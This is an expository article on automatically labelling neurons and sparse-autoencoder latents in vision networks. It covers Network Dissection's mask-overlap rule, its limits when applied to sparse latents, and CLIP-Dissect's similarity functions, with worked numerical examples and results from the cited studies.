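# Automatic labels for units in vision networks, from Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect to sparse autoencoder latents

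## Neurons, sparse latents and what a label claims

Automatic unit labelling is part of interpretability research, the study of what trained neural networks compute internally. A labelling method identifies which images activate one small component of a vision network, then gives that component a word or sentence as a label, such as "striped" or "dog snout". Network Dissection did this for the neurons of image classifiers in 2017. Researchers have since applied the idea to sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks whose components they hope will be easier to name than neurons.

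*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit broadly, as any function that turns an input into a single number. A neuron is a unit of the original network, while a latent is a unit of a sparse autoencoder later trained on that network. A unit's activation is the number it gives for an image or for one region of an image.

### Channels, patch tokens and CLIP

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At each position, a filter multiplies the values under it by its weights and adds up the products. Each filter's sums, laid out by position, form a coarse map of the image called a channel. A channel of 7 by 7 positions gives 49 activations per image, one per region, and their mean or maximum gives a single activation for the whole image. By convention, researchers treat the entire channel as one neuron because the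 same weights produce every number in it. Some of these neurons are easy to interpret. *Zoom In*, an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, describes neurons that each respond to curves in one orientation. As the image rotates, one neuron gradually stops firing while the neuron for the next orientation starts.

A vision transformer has no such filters after its first step. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image of H by W pixels into square patches of P by P pixels. This gives N = HW/P² patches, or 196 for a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the Base model, 1,024 in the Large one), adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, and sends the sequence through layers of self-attention, which can pass information between any two vectors. The vector for a patch is called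 a patch token. The sequence also includes one vector that corresponds to no patch, the class token (CLS), and its final state represents the whole image. A single coordinate therefore has 196 activations per image across the patch tokens and one in the class token.

Much of the labelling literature rests on a particular pair of networks called CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. Each encoder ends in a linear projection into a shared space, so an image and a phrase both become vectors of the same length (embeddings), and one can compare them by cosine similarity:

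cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each training batch contains N matching pairs, and the objective raises the cosine similarity of those pairs while lowering that of the N² − N wrong pairings. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives more than a billion wrong pairings per step.

Once CLIP is trained, anyone can score any image against any phrase, such as "striped", without a human annotator, by encoding both and taking the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. For this reason, researchers use CLIP to label the units of other networks, and its own image encoder is among the networks whose units they most want to label.

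### Superposition

Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Zoom In* calls such neurons polysemantic. Synthetic images optimised to activate this one contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so no subtle property common to cats and cars explains its responses. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint traces of several others. This interference stays low as long as few features are active together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022)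 produced superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were often active, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. They left open how far this generalises to real networks. InceptionV1 has at least one natural case, in which a neuron in one layer detects cars and the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

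Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that features have more reason to line up with some units than with others, which affects every comparison between latents and neurons. A convolutional channel passes through its own nonlinearity, which gives features some reason to line up with channels. A transformer's residual stream, the vectors that run from layer to layer, has no special axes. Rotating all of these vectors and undoing the rotation in the next set of weights would leave the network's behavior unchanged. A single coordinate of such a vector still counts as a unit, but there is little reason to expect it to mean anything.

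### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, and only a few are active at a time, one can try to learn the directions from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by compressing nothing. It rewrites each activation vector as a much longer code that is almost all zeros, then rebuilds the vector from the code. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, worked on language models, but the equations carry over to vision unchanged. For an activation vector x, the standard version computes

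z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)  (encoder)

x̂ = Dz + b  (decoder)

where E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the code z is a latent. Column i of D is the decoder vector of latent i, so the reconstruction x̂ is simply b plus a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by its latent's activation. The latents with their decoder vectors make up the dictionary. Training minimises

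‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of the code's entries, so every active latent increases the loss.

The TopK version drops the penalty and trains on the reconstruction error alone. It enforces sparsity directly by computing z = TopK(E(x − b)), which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

In a toy example with invented numbers, the embedding is x = (2.1, 0.6, 0.7) and the dictionary has four latents. The offsets are zero and the encoder's rows equal the decoder vectors, so each encoder output is the dot product of x with a decoder vector.

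| Latent | Decoder vector | Encoder output | Code with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.70 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2.10 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.92 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.1, 0.552, 0.736). The squared error is 0.0036, less than 0.1% of the squared length of x. If latent 1 stood for stripes and latent 2 for dogs, the code would represent x as strongly striped and somewhat doglike.

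Gao and colleagues prefer TopK to an L1 penalty, which shrinks every active latent as well as silencing the idle ones. In the same example, with the same two latents active and λ = 0.2, the L1 loss is lowest at activations of 2.00 and 0.82, both 0.1 too low. TopK also lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. In their experiments with large dictionaries, up to 90% of latents went dead without countermeasures, meaning that they stopped activating on any input and so could not be labelled.

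Vision researchers use these two versions and several related ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so one image may use more latents than another; JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent; and Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

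*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that sparse latents are cleaner than neurons in CLIP. Its score averages the similarity of image pairs, weighting each pair by how strongly both images activate the unit. The best original coordinate scored 0.01 at every layer tested, while the best BatchTopK latents scored between 0.57 and 1.00. In a user study, people asked which of two image sets was more unified agreed with the score 79% of the time. The gap is real but probably overstates the SAE's advantage. The coordinates come from vectors without special axes, and a coordinate that takes middling values on nearly every image spreads its weight over random pairs, so it can score low even if its strongest images are similar.

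The training objective also does not require latents to match concepts that a person would recognise. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue that a large, sparse, nearly orthogonal dictionary is at most a necessary condition for such a match. Some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026), so no single latent can fully represent them.

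### Whole-image and patch-level dictionaries

The two main kinds of input for training a vision SAE are whole-image embeddings and patch tokens. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained their SAE on CLIP's final image embeddings, one vector per image. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained theirs on patch tokens, so each latent has an activation map over the image.

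Whether an SAE is trained on patches or whole-image embeddings determines which labelling methods can be used. A method that compares a unit's activation map with outlines of objects needs patches, because a latent on a whole-image embedding has no map. A method that compares a latent's decoder vector with word embeddings needs an SAE trained on CLIP's final embeddings, because CLIP's training aligned images and text only there. Methods that need one activation per image work with both kinds of latent, once each patch-level map is reduced to a single number.

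The method used to reduce patch activations to one score per image can change which top-activating images a labelling method receives for a latent. Chiaburu and colleagues take the maximum over patches. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a labelling paper that uses both kinds of SAE (30,000 latents on CLIP's class token, 49,152 on patch tokens), takes the average. Suppose a latent activates at 9.8 on the one patch of 196 that contains a small bird and at zero on the rest, while in a second image it activates at 0.1 on every patch. The maximum ranks the bird image higher (9.8 against 0.1), but the average ranks the second image higher (0.1 against 0.05).

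Self-attention also complicates the labeling of patch tokens, because it lets them absorb information from anywhere in the image. A few tokens, called outliers, have unusually large norms, and earlier work associates them with information about the whole image. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) took two crops of the same picture, shifted by a single patch. Within the region where both crops had identical pixels, they measured how far the class token's attention to each kind of token moved between the crops. In one CLIP model, the distance was about 5.4 for outliers and 2.5 for ordinary tokens. A latent that fires on an outlier token may therefore highlight a patch of sky while responding to the whole scene, and a label based on that patch alone would be wrong.

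### What a label claims

Labeling a unit "Brazil" means predicting which inputs activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues say a label should give people a readable approximation of the function from input to activation, including which inputs activate the unit strongly and which do not. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP latent that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, and stays inactive on Machu Picchu and the Argentinian flag. In an SAE trained on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, they found a latent that also fired on the Brazilian pictures, but its strongest activations in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were on lamps. The label "Brazil" fits both latents on the original pictures, but it correctly predicts responses to new images only for the CLIP latent.

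A label describes what activates a unit, but not how the unit affects the network's output. It can also be accurate for ordinary photographs without specifying what in the image causes the activation. Ro and colleagues point out that a latent labeled "dog" may combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mostly to a patch of fur.

Oikarinen and colleagues sorted existing ways of evaluating labels by four components. A labelling method faces the same four decisions, because finding a label usually means scoring candidates and keeping the best:

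1. How to summarise activations: per pixel, per patch or per image, and as graded values or as a plain on and off.
2. Which probe images to record them on. A concept absent from those images can hardly earn a label.
3. Where the concepts come from: a fixed vocabulary that people have annotated, a word list that CLIP scores against the images, or free sentences from a language model.
4. What rule matches activations to concepts, such as the overlap of two regions or a correlation.

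Network Dissection, for instance, works pixel by pixel on images with annotated regions and matches units to concepts by overlap. The method of Rao and colleagues is unusual because it names a latent from its decoder vector alone, so it doesn't require the first two decisions once the SAE is trained.

### How a latent differs from a neuron

All of this applies to both neurons and latents. Most labelling methods were built for neurons, and three properties of latents change how those methods behave.

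A latent is zero on most images. If 64 of 30,000 latents are active on each image, the average latent is active on about 0.2% of images, or about 21 in a probe set of 10,000. A rule that treats a unit's top 1% of images as its strong activations would pick 100 images, and about 79 of them would have an activation of zero and be ranked arbitrarily. Klotz and colleagues avoid this by counting a latent as active whenever its value exceeds zero, but this gives the weakest activation the same weight as the strongest.

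A latent's direction is its decoder vector, which is learned, whereas a neuron's direction is just its own axis. One can compare the decoder vector with other vectors or use it for an intervention. Raising latent 2 in the example above by 1 moves the reconstruction by exactly (0, 0.6, 0.8). Stevens and colleagues edit vision transformers with such interventions. They encode a patch token, change one entry of the code, decode it, add back the part of the original that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and run the rest of the network.

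A latent is defined only within one trained dictionary, as the naming scheme of Stevens and colleagues shows. CLIP-24K/20652, which responds to crashes and damaged metal, is latent number 20,652 in a particular SAE with 24,576 latents on CLIP. Latent 20,652 in another SAE on the same network may have nothing to do with crashes. The other SAE may also have no close counterpart, because a different dictionary can divide one concept among several latents (feature splitting) or have a general latent that fails to activate on cases covered by a more specific one (feature absorption). The neuron 4e:55, by contrast, remains the same unit as long as InceptionV1's weights don't change.

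## Labels from overlap with segmentation masks

Network Dissection compares the part of an image where a unit is strongly active with the part that carries an annotation such as "dog". If the two regions overlap enough across a large set of images, the unit gets the label "dog". Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the method for convolutional networks in *Network Dissection* (2017). *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) added experiments and discussed where the labels can go wrong.

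### From activation map to label

The probe images come from Broden, a data set that Bau and colleagues assembled from five older collections. It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories. (The rows below add up to more, presumably because some words belong to two categories.)

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
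| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

Most annotations are pixel-accurate outlines, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. Software assigned one of eleven colour names to every pixel. A pixel can have several labels at once. For example, a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, removed 29 overly general words such as "machine", and kept only concepts with at least ten images.

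A unit gets its label in five steps:

1. Run the network on every Broden image and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all map positions in the data set.
3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the annotations by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid points with weighted averages. Mark every pixel at or above T. The marked pixels form the activation mask M.
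4. For each concept c, compare M with the concept's annotation mask L:

   IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

   where both sums run over images.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a unit's activation mask contains 50,000 pixels, the "dog" annotations contain 200,000, and 20,000 pixels are in both. The union has 50,000 + 200,000 − 20,000 = 230,000 pixels, so the IoU is 20,000 / 230,000 = 0.087. The unit qualifies as a dog detector, although 60% of its active pixels are not on dogs and it misses 90% of the dog pixels.

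The cut-off itself is even more lenient. With masks of these sizes, an overlap of about 9,600 pixels gives an IoU of 0.04, so a unit could get the label even if 81% of its active pixels fell outside the concept. This overlap is still far above chance. If the 50,000 active pixels are 0.5% of all pixels, there are 10 million in total, and dogs cover 2% of them. A randomly placed mask would then share only about 1,000 pixels with dogs, for an IoU of 0.004. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. Comparing networks by their number of detectors is therefore safer than relying on any absolute count of interpretable units.

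### Which concepts a small mask can match

The threshold fixes the size of the activation mask before any comparison with a concept, which limits the IoU a concept can reach. In the example, even if every active pixel were on a dog, the IoU would be 50,000 / 200,000 = 0.25. In general, if the mask covers a fraction *a* of the pixels and the concept covers a larger fraction *q*, the IoU cannot exceed *a*/*q*. With *a* = 0.5%, a concept that covers 12.5% or more of the pixels cannot have an IoU above 0.04.

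Whether a is really 0.5% depends on which images count. Bau and colleagues set T over all of Broden, but they sum the IoU only over images with at least one label in the concept's category, since an image without texture labels gives no evidence about textures. A unit may be more or less active on those images than on the whole data set. (Interpolation also shifts the share slightly, because they choose T on the small maps before enlarging them.)

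For colours, the 12.5% limit holds almost exactly because every image has colour labels. The eleven colours each cover 9.1% of the pixels on average, so a common colour could easily exceed the limit, and no unit could then get it as a label. By contrast, at most 6,580 of the 59,250 or more images in Broden have texture labels (47 textures with 140 images each). A unit that responded only to those images would be active at 4.5% or more of their positions, so no texture would be too widespread to be its label.

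Very rare concepts have the opposite problem, since the IoU cannot exceed q/a when the concept is smaller than the mask. At a = 0.5%, a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the counted pixels cannot reach the IoU threshold of 0.04. Ten images are enough for a concept to enter Broden, but an object that appears in 10 of 20,000 counted images and fills a tenth of each covers only 0.005% of the pixels, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.01.

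A concept's size can also determine which label a unit gets when two labels pass the threshold. Suppose all 50,000 of a unit's active pixels are on dogs, which cover 200,000 pixels in total, and half are on heads, which cover 50,000. "Dog" scores 50,000 / 200,000 = 0.25, and "head" scores 25,000 / 75,000 = 0.33. The unit is labeled "head", although only half of its active pixels are on heads.

Zhou and colleagues varied the activation quantile, normally 0.5%, from 0.25% to 4%. At looser settings, more units received labels for colours, textures and large regions. For example, a unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses both received the label "brown". Zhou and colleagues conclude that a tight threshold brings out what a unit is specifically selective for. That may well be so, but part of the shift is arithmetic, because the largest concept that can reach an IoU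 of 0.04 covers 6.25% of the pixels at the tightest setting and all of them at the loosest.

### Results for layers, networks and training tasks

The researchers checked the labels with raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had trained the network, an early image classifier called AlexNet with five convolutional layers, to recognise places. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from people and others from Network Dissection. The last column covers only units for which raters had accepted a human description.

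| Layer | Units | Units with an accepted human description | Of these, colour or texture | Of these, object | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 56% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 109 | 54% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 127 | 59% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 114 | 71% |

Raters accepted the human phrases 76% to 91% of the time, and the automatic labels came closest to the human ones at the last layer. Broden has few colour and texture words, and they fit the early layers poorly. Some disagreements were about the level of description. For example, people named one conv4 unit "windows", while the method assigned it "chequered". The test also favours labels that fit a unit's strongest responses, because raters never saw the weaker ones.

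Bau and colleagues compare networks by counting unique detectors, the different concepts that at least one unit in a layer matches. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG had the most per unit. Networks trained on places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a kitchen or a street requires recognising many objects. The best detectors for buses and aeroplanes, in DenseNet and ResNet, had IoUs above 0.25, far above the cut-off.

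Networks trained on tasks without human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey images had almost no colour detectors, probably because its input contained no colour.

A unit's label can also change with further training. When Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on places, 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept their concept. One unit switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

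### Random rotations and learned dictionaries

All of these counts are based on the assumption that a single neuron is a natural thing to label. Earlier work had suggested that random combinations of neurons are just as interpretable as single neurons. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 channels of AlexNet's conv5 layer. They drew a random rotation Q and replaced the activation vector r at each position with Qr, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of all 256 channels. They then labelled the new units in the same way.

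The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the amount of rotation. Lost information cannot explain the drop, because multiplying by the transpose of Q restores the original vectors exactly. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers of a similar network, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% on rotated activations and to 51.9% on unrotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

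Judging by its top images, one rotated unit looked like a highly consistent head detector, but its IoU was lower than that of the best single neuron for heads. Scoring the whole data set helps because it can reveal differences like this, which a person looking only at the top images would miss.

This result doesn't count against sparse autoencoders. Their latents are also combinations of neurons, but an SAE learns its directions, while a rotation picks them at random. In 256 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√256 ≈ 0.06 in magnitude, so a random direction mixes small amounts of almost every feature. If the direction for "striped" had a cosine similarity of 0.6 with its nearest neuron and 0.95 with a latent's decoder vector (invented numbers), the neuron would match "striped" much better than a random direction typically would, and the latent would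 match it better still.

The neurons' advantage over a random basis depends on the network. Zhou and colleagues found fewer detectors in an AlexNet with batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each layer's activations. They suspect that batch normalisation lets features drift away from the channel axes more easily during training. The rotation result therefore may not carry over to a transformer's residual stream, which has no special axes.

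The count of unique detectors would not be a fair way to compare a dictionary with neurons, because more units mean more chances to match a concept. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 64 times as many units as conv5's original 256 channels. Tripling conv5 to 768 channels increased the number of unique detectors, although widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 brought no significant further gain. Mask overlap can still be measured for any direction. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives each of its learned directions a concept name and an IoU.

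### Masks from a segmentation network

The method works only on Broden's images because it needs their human-annotated masks. In a 2020 follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau and colleagues replaced these masks with the output of a segmentation network, a model trained to assign a concept to each pixel. This allows any picture to be used as a probe image, including one produced by a generative network. But the segmentation network's mistakes can lead to wrong labels, and the labels are still limited to the concepts it was trained to recognize.

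The follow-up also tested whether labelled units matter to the network. In a scene classifier, the researchers set the activations of the few units most important to a scene to zero, which sharply reduced accuracy on that scene. In a network that generates pictures of scenes, switching off units that matched trees removed trees from the pictures. The generator result supports the labels more directly, because the object that disappears is the one in the label. A drop in classification accuracy shows that the units are useful for recognising a scene, but it would occur whether their labels were right or wrong.

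Stevens and colleagues made a similar intervention in DINOv2. They suppressed a "sand" latent at every patch and passed the edited tokens to a segmentation layer they had trained on top of the network. The predicted labels for beach patches changed from "sand" to "earth, ground" and "water", while those for the rest of the picture barely changed.

### Applying the rule to a sparse latent

A patch-level latent can go through the same five steps, but the first problem is setting the threshold. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. In the dictionary that best matched annotated concepts, 64 latents are active per patch, so the average latent is active at 64 / 16,384 = 0.39% of positions. No positive threshold leaves such a latent active at 0.5%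 of positions, so its top 0.5% quantile is zero.

When T = 0, the rule marks every pixel of every image, because it marks pixels at or above T and a latent is never negative. The IoU with any concept then equals the share of pixels that the concept covers, so every latent with T = 0 gets the same label, the most widespread concept in the data. Marking only pixels strictly above zero fixes this. The mask then shows only whether the latent is active at each pixel, as in the rule that Klotz and colleagues use.

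The mask's size is also no longer fixed, so the range of concepts it can match depends on how often the latent fires. The table applies the earlier limits to an average latent in each of three of Beattie and colleagues' dictionaries. It ignores interpolation and assumes that the latent fires equally often on the counted images.

| Dictionary | Active latents per patch | Positions where the average latent fires | Share of pixels a concept must cover to reach an IoU of 0.04 |
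|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 379.2 | 2.3% | 0.02% to 12.5% |
| Matryoshka with TopK | 64 | 0.39% | 0.016% to 9.8% |
| Matryoshka with ReLU | 6.5 | 0.04% | 0.0016% to 1.0% |

In the ReLU dictionary, the average latent fires often enough for the original threshold to work. In the sparsest dictionary, the rule can assign labels for rare objects, but a latent that fired only on sky would not be labeled "sky" if sky covered more than 1% of the pixels. Two SAEs on the same network could therefore get different labels partly because of their sparsity settings. Individual latents also fire far more or less often than the average, so the rule would treat them differently even within one dictionary.

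Zhou and colleagues noted a related problem for neurons, where a unit that detects only the legs of wooden stools scores poorly on "chair" because it covers so little of each chair. The same would happen to any latent that detects something narrower than the nearest annotated concept.

Interpolation is also a problem when the threshold is zero. If a single 16 by 16 pixel patch is active and all its neighbours are at zero, bilinear interpolation gives positive values all the way to the centres of the neighbouring patches, so the mask grows from 256 pixels to about 1,024. An object that filled the active patch exactly would get an IoU of 0.25 instead of 1. Copying each patch's value to all of its pixels avoids this.

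Even then, the patch grid limits the overlap. If an 8 by 8 pixel bird sits inside one active 16 by 16 patch, its IoU cannot exceed 64 / 256 = 0.25. That is still well above the cut-off, so the patch size will more often change which concept has the highest IoU than leave the unit without a label. Convolutional networks have the same limitation. A 7 by 7 channel on a 224 by 224 image has cells 32 pixels wide, twice as wide as these patches.

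### Latents scored against masks

Two studies from 2025 compare vision latents with the masks of ADE20K, a collection of annotated scene photographs, and both avoid a fixed threshold. Beattie and colleagues use average precision. For each class, such as "toilet", they pick the latent that best predicts which patches show it, then rank all patches by that latent's score. Average precision is 1 if all the patches of the class come first, and roughly the share of patches that belong to the class if the order is random. Because it uses the whole ranking, it can still reach 1 for a widespread class.

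They trained on ImageNet without labels and used ADE20K only for evaluation. The comparison methods were PCA, which finds the directions along which activations vary most; SemiNMF, which rebuilds activations from non-negative amounts of learned vectors; and k-means, which groups patches into clusters. Coverage is the share of classes for which the best unit reaches an average precision of 0.3.

| Method | Mean average precision | Coverage | Purity of the top 16 patches |
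|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.389 | 57.6% | 0.788 |

The last column is the share of a unit's 16 strongest patches that belong to a single class. K-means scores slightly higher on this measure than the best SAE in the table, but its mean average precision is less than a tenth of the SAE's. A cluster can consist almost entirely of patches from one class and still cover only a small part of that class. Looking only at the strongest patches would have hidden this, as it did with the rotated head detector.

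Size might explain part of the SAEs' advantage over PCA, which had at most 1,024 components to choose from. It cannot explain their advantage over k-means, which had 16,384 clusters, as many as the SAEs had latents. The study did not include DINOv3's own coordinates, so it does not measure how much latents improve on neurons.

Beattie and colleagues also match in the opposite direction from Bau and colleagues' Network Dissection. They look for the best latent for each class, rather than the best concept for each unit. With 151 classes, they pick at most 151 of the 16,384 latents, and the scores don't show whether the rest have a nameable meaning.

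Some of their other results resemble those for neurons. Average precision rose with depth, from 0.076 at layer 14 to 0.319 at layer 24 for Matryoshka SAEs without TopK. On photographs of fish with ten annotated body parts, the mean was 0.543, but the latents matched parts that cover few patches much less well. The results also depended heavily on the network. With the same kind of SAE on Perception Encoder, which learns from images and text as CLIP does, the ADE20K score was only 0.110.

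Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, tested SAE latents from CLIP itself. They matched latents to 150 ADE20K classes on training images, then treated the latents' activations as rough masks on 2,000 validation images. Their score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is closely related to average precision. The latents scored 0.399, while attention maps from LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2, two models that answer questions about images, scored 0.302 and 0.098. Four SAEs trained from different random starts gave nearly identical averages. Scores were highest for large regions such as lakes and fell for small objects, which Choi and Lim attribute to the 16 by 16 grid of patches. This is good evidence that some CLIP latents are active in the right places, but the baselines were attention maps, so a direct comparison between latents and neurons is still missing.

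### Latents that fire away from their concept

Any score based on overlap assumes that a unit is active where its concept appears. Self-attention can break that assumption by carrying information from one patch to another. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how often the tokens that most activate a latent fall inside the bounding box of its concept. DINOv2 scored highest, followed by I-JEPA and then CLIP. Unlike CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA were trained without text. In one CLIP example, a token activated the "cat" latent although the cat was in other patches. CLIP's score improved with larger language models attached to the encoder, so CLIP's own tokens may not account for the whole gap.

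*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes "Elsewhere" concepts in DINO, which are active across much of an image that contains an object such as a rabbit, but not on the object itself. The activation vanishes if the rabbit is removed. Such a unit would score almost zero for "rabbit" on mask overlap and might be labeled "grass", although grass without a rabbit does not activate it.

One possible fix is to replace the activation map with an attribution map, which estimates how much each image patch contributed to the latent's activation. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) compares the two on CLIP latents using insertion tests, which add patches to an image in order of estimated importance and track how the activation changes. Attribution was better than raw activation at identifying the patches responsible, and it helped modestly even for latents that fire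 on their own concept. Scoring attribution maps against masks would handle the rabbit case better, but it would require an extra computation for every latent and image.

*CFM* (2026) adjusts CLIP's patch tokens before training a Matryoshka SAE on them. It does this with a small convolutional layer trained to imitate DINO's map of which patches belong together. The adjustment is meant to produce latents that activate within the objects they represent, but the resulting labels describe the adjusted tokens and may not apply to CLIP's original ones.

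## Labels from similarity to CLIP's image and text scores

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced Network Dissection's concept masks with CLIP's scores for how well each word fits each image, so any pictures can serve as probe images and any word list as the vocabulary. But because CLIP scores whole images, the method compares one activation per image with one score per image and ignores where in the image the unit was active.

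### From activations to a word

The inputs are N probe images and a vocabulary of M words, usually the 20,000 most common English words. A unit gets its label in three steps:

1. Encode the images and the words with CLIP, and take the dot product of every image embedding with every word embedding. The results form the concept-activation matrix P, with N rows and M columns. The column for "striped" contains that word's score on every image.
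2. Run the network on the same images and average the unit's activation map over its positions. This gives N numbers, the unit's activation vector q.
3. Compare q with every column of P and give the unit the word whose column is most similar.

The matrix does not depend on the network, so the same matrix can be used for every unit. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of the convolutional network ResNet-50 in 3 minutes 50 seconds on one GPU. On the same hardware, Network Dissection took more than four hours, and MILAN, which uses a trained captioning model to describe a unit's top-activating images, took 55 minutes 30 seconds. This speed is useful for labelling dictionaries with tens of thousands of latents.

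This labeling method also works for any architecture. In a vision transformer trained to classify objects, the units with the highest similarity scores responded to places, such as kitchens and highways.

### Four similarity functions

Most of the method's accuracy depends on how step 3 measures similarity. Oikarinen and Weng tested four functions.

**Cosine similarity** treats q and P_t, the column for word t, as two long vectors:

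sim(t, q) = P_t · q / (‖P_t‖ ‖q‖)

It performed poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. If a unit activates at 5 on 50 images and at 0.5 on another 9,950, the weak activations make up 95% of the total.

**Rank reorder** measures whether the word and the unit put the images in the same order. It builds a vector q′ from the unit's own activations by giving the largest one to the image on which the word scores highest, the second largest to the next image, and so on. Then

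sim(t, q) = −‖q′ − q‖_p

where ‖·‖_p raises the size of each difference to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. Identical orders give 0, the best possible value. Suppose a unit's activations on three images are (5, 3, 0), and a word scores highest on the third image, then the first, then the second. This gives q′ = (3, 0, 5), and with p = 3, the value in the experiments, the similarity is −(2³ + 3³ + 5³)^(1/3) = −5.4. Oikarinen and Weng used only the 5% of images that activate the unit most.

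**WPMI** (weighted pointwise mutual information) first turns CLIP's scores into probabilities:

p(t | x) = exp(a P_xt) / Σ_s exp(a P_xs)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities for one image add up to 1. The constant a controls how strongly they concentrate on the best words. If B is the set of images that activate the unit most, then

sim(t, q) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t), where p(t | B) = Π p(t | x) over the images in B

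The first term is high if the word fits every image in B. The second subtracts the word's prior p(t), which measures how well the word fits the images that most strongly activate units in general. This stops a word that suits almost any picture from becoming the label of every unit. The experiments used the top 28 images, a = 2 and λ = 0.6.

**SoftWPMI** replaces the fixed set B with a membership w(x) between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that image x belongs among the unit's examples:

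sim(t, q) = Σ log(1 + w(x)(p(t | x) − 1)) − λ log p(t), summed over all probe images

The table compares the four functions on ResNet-50's final layer, where each unit stands for one ImageNet class, so the right label is known. Accuracy is the share of units that receive exactly the right name from the 1,000 class names. The last column gives results for the 20,000-word vocabulary instead, scored by how close the label is to the class name in the embedding space of mpnet, a sentence encoder. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs.

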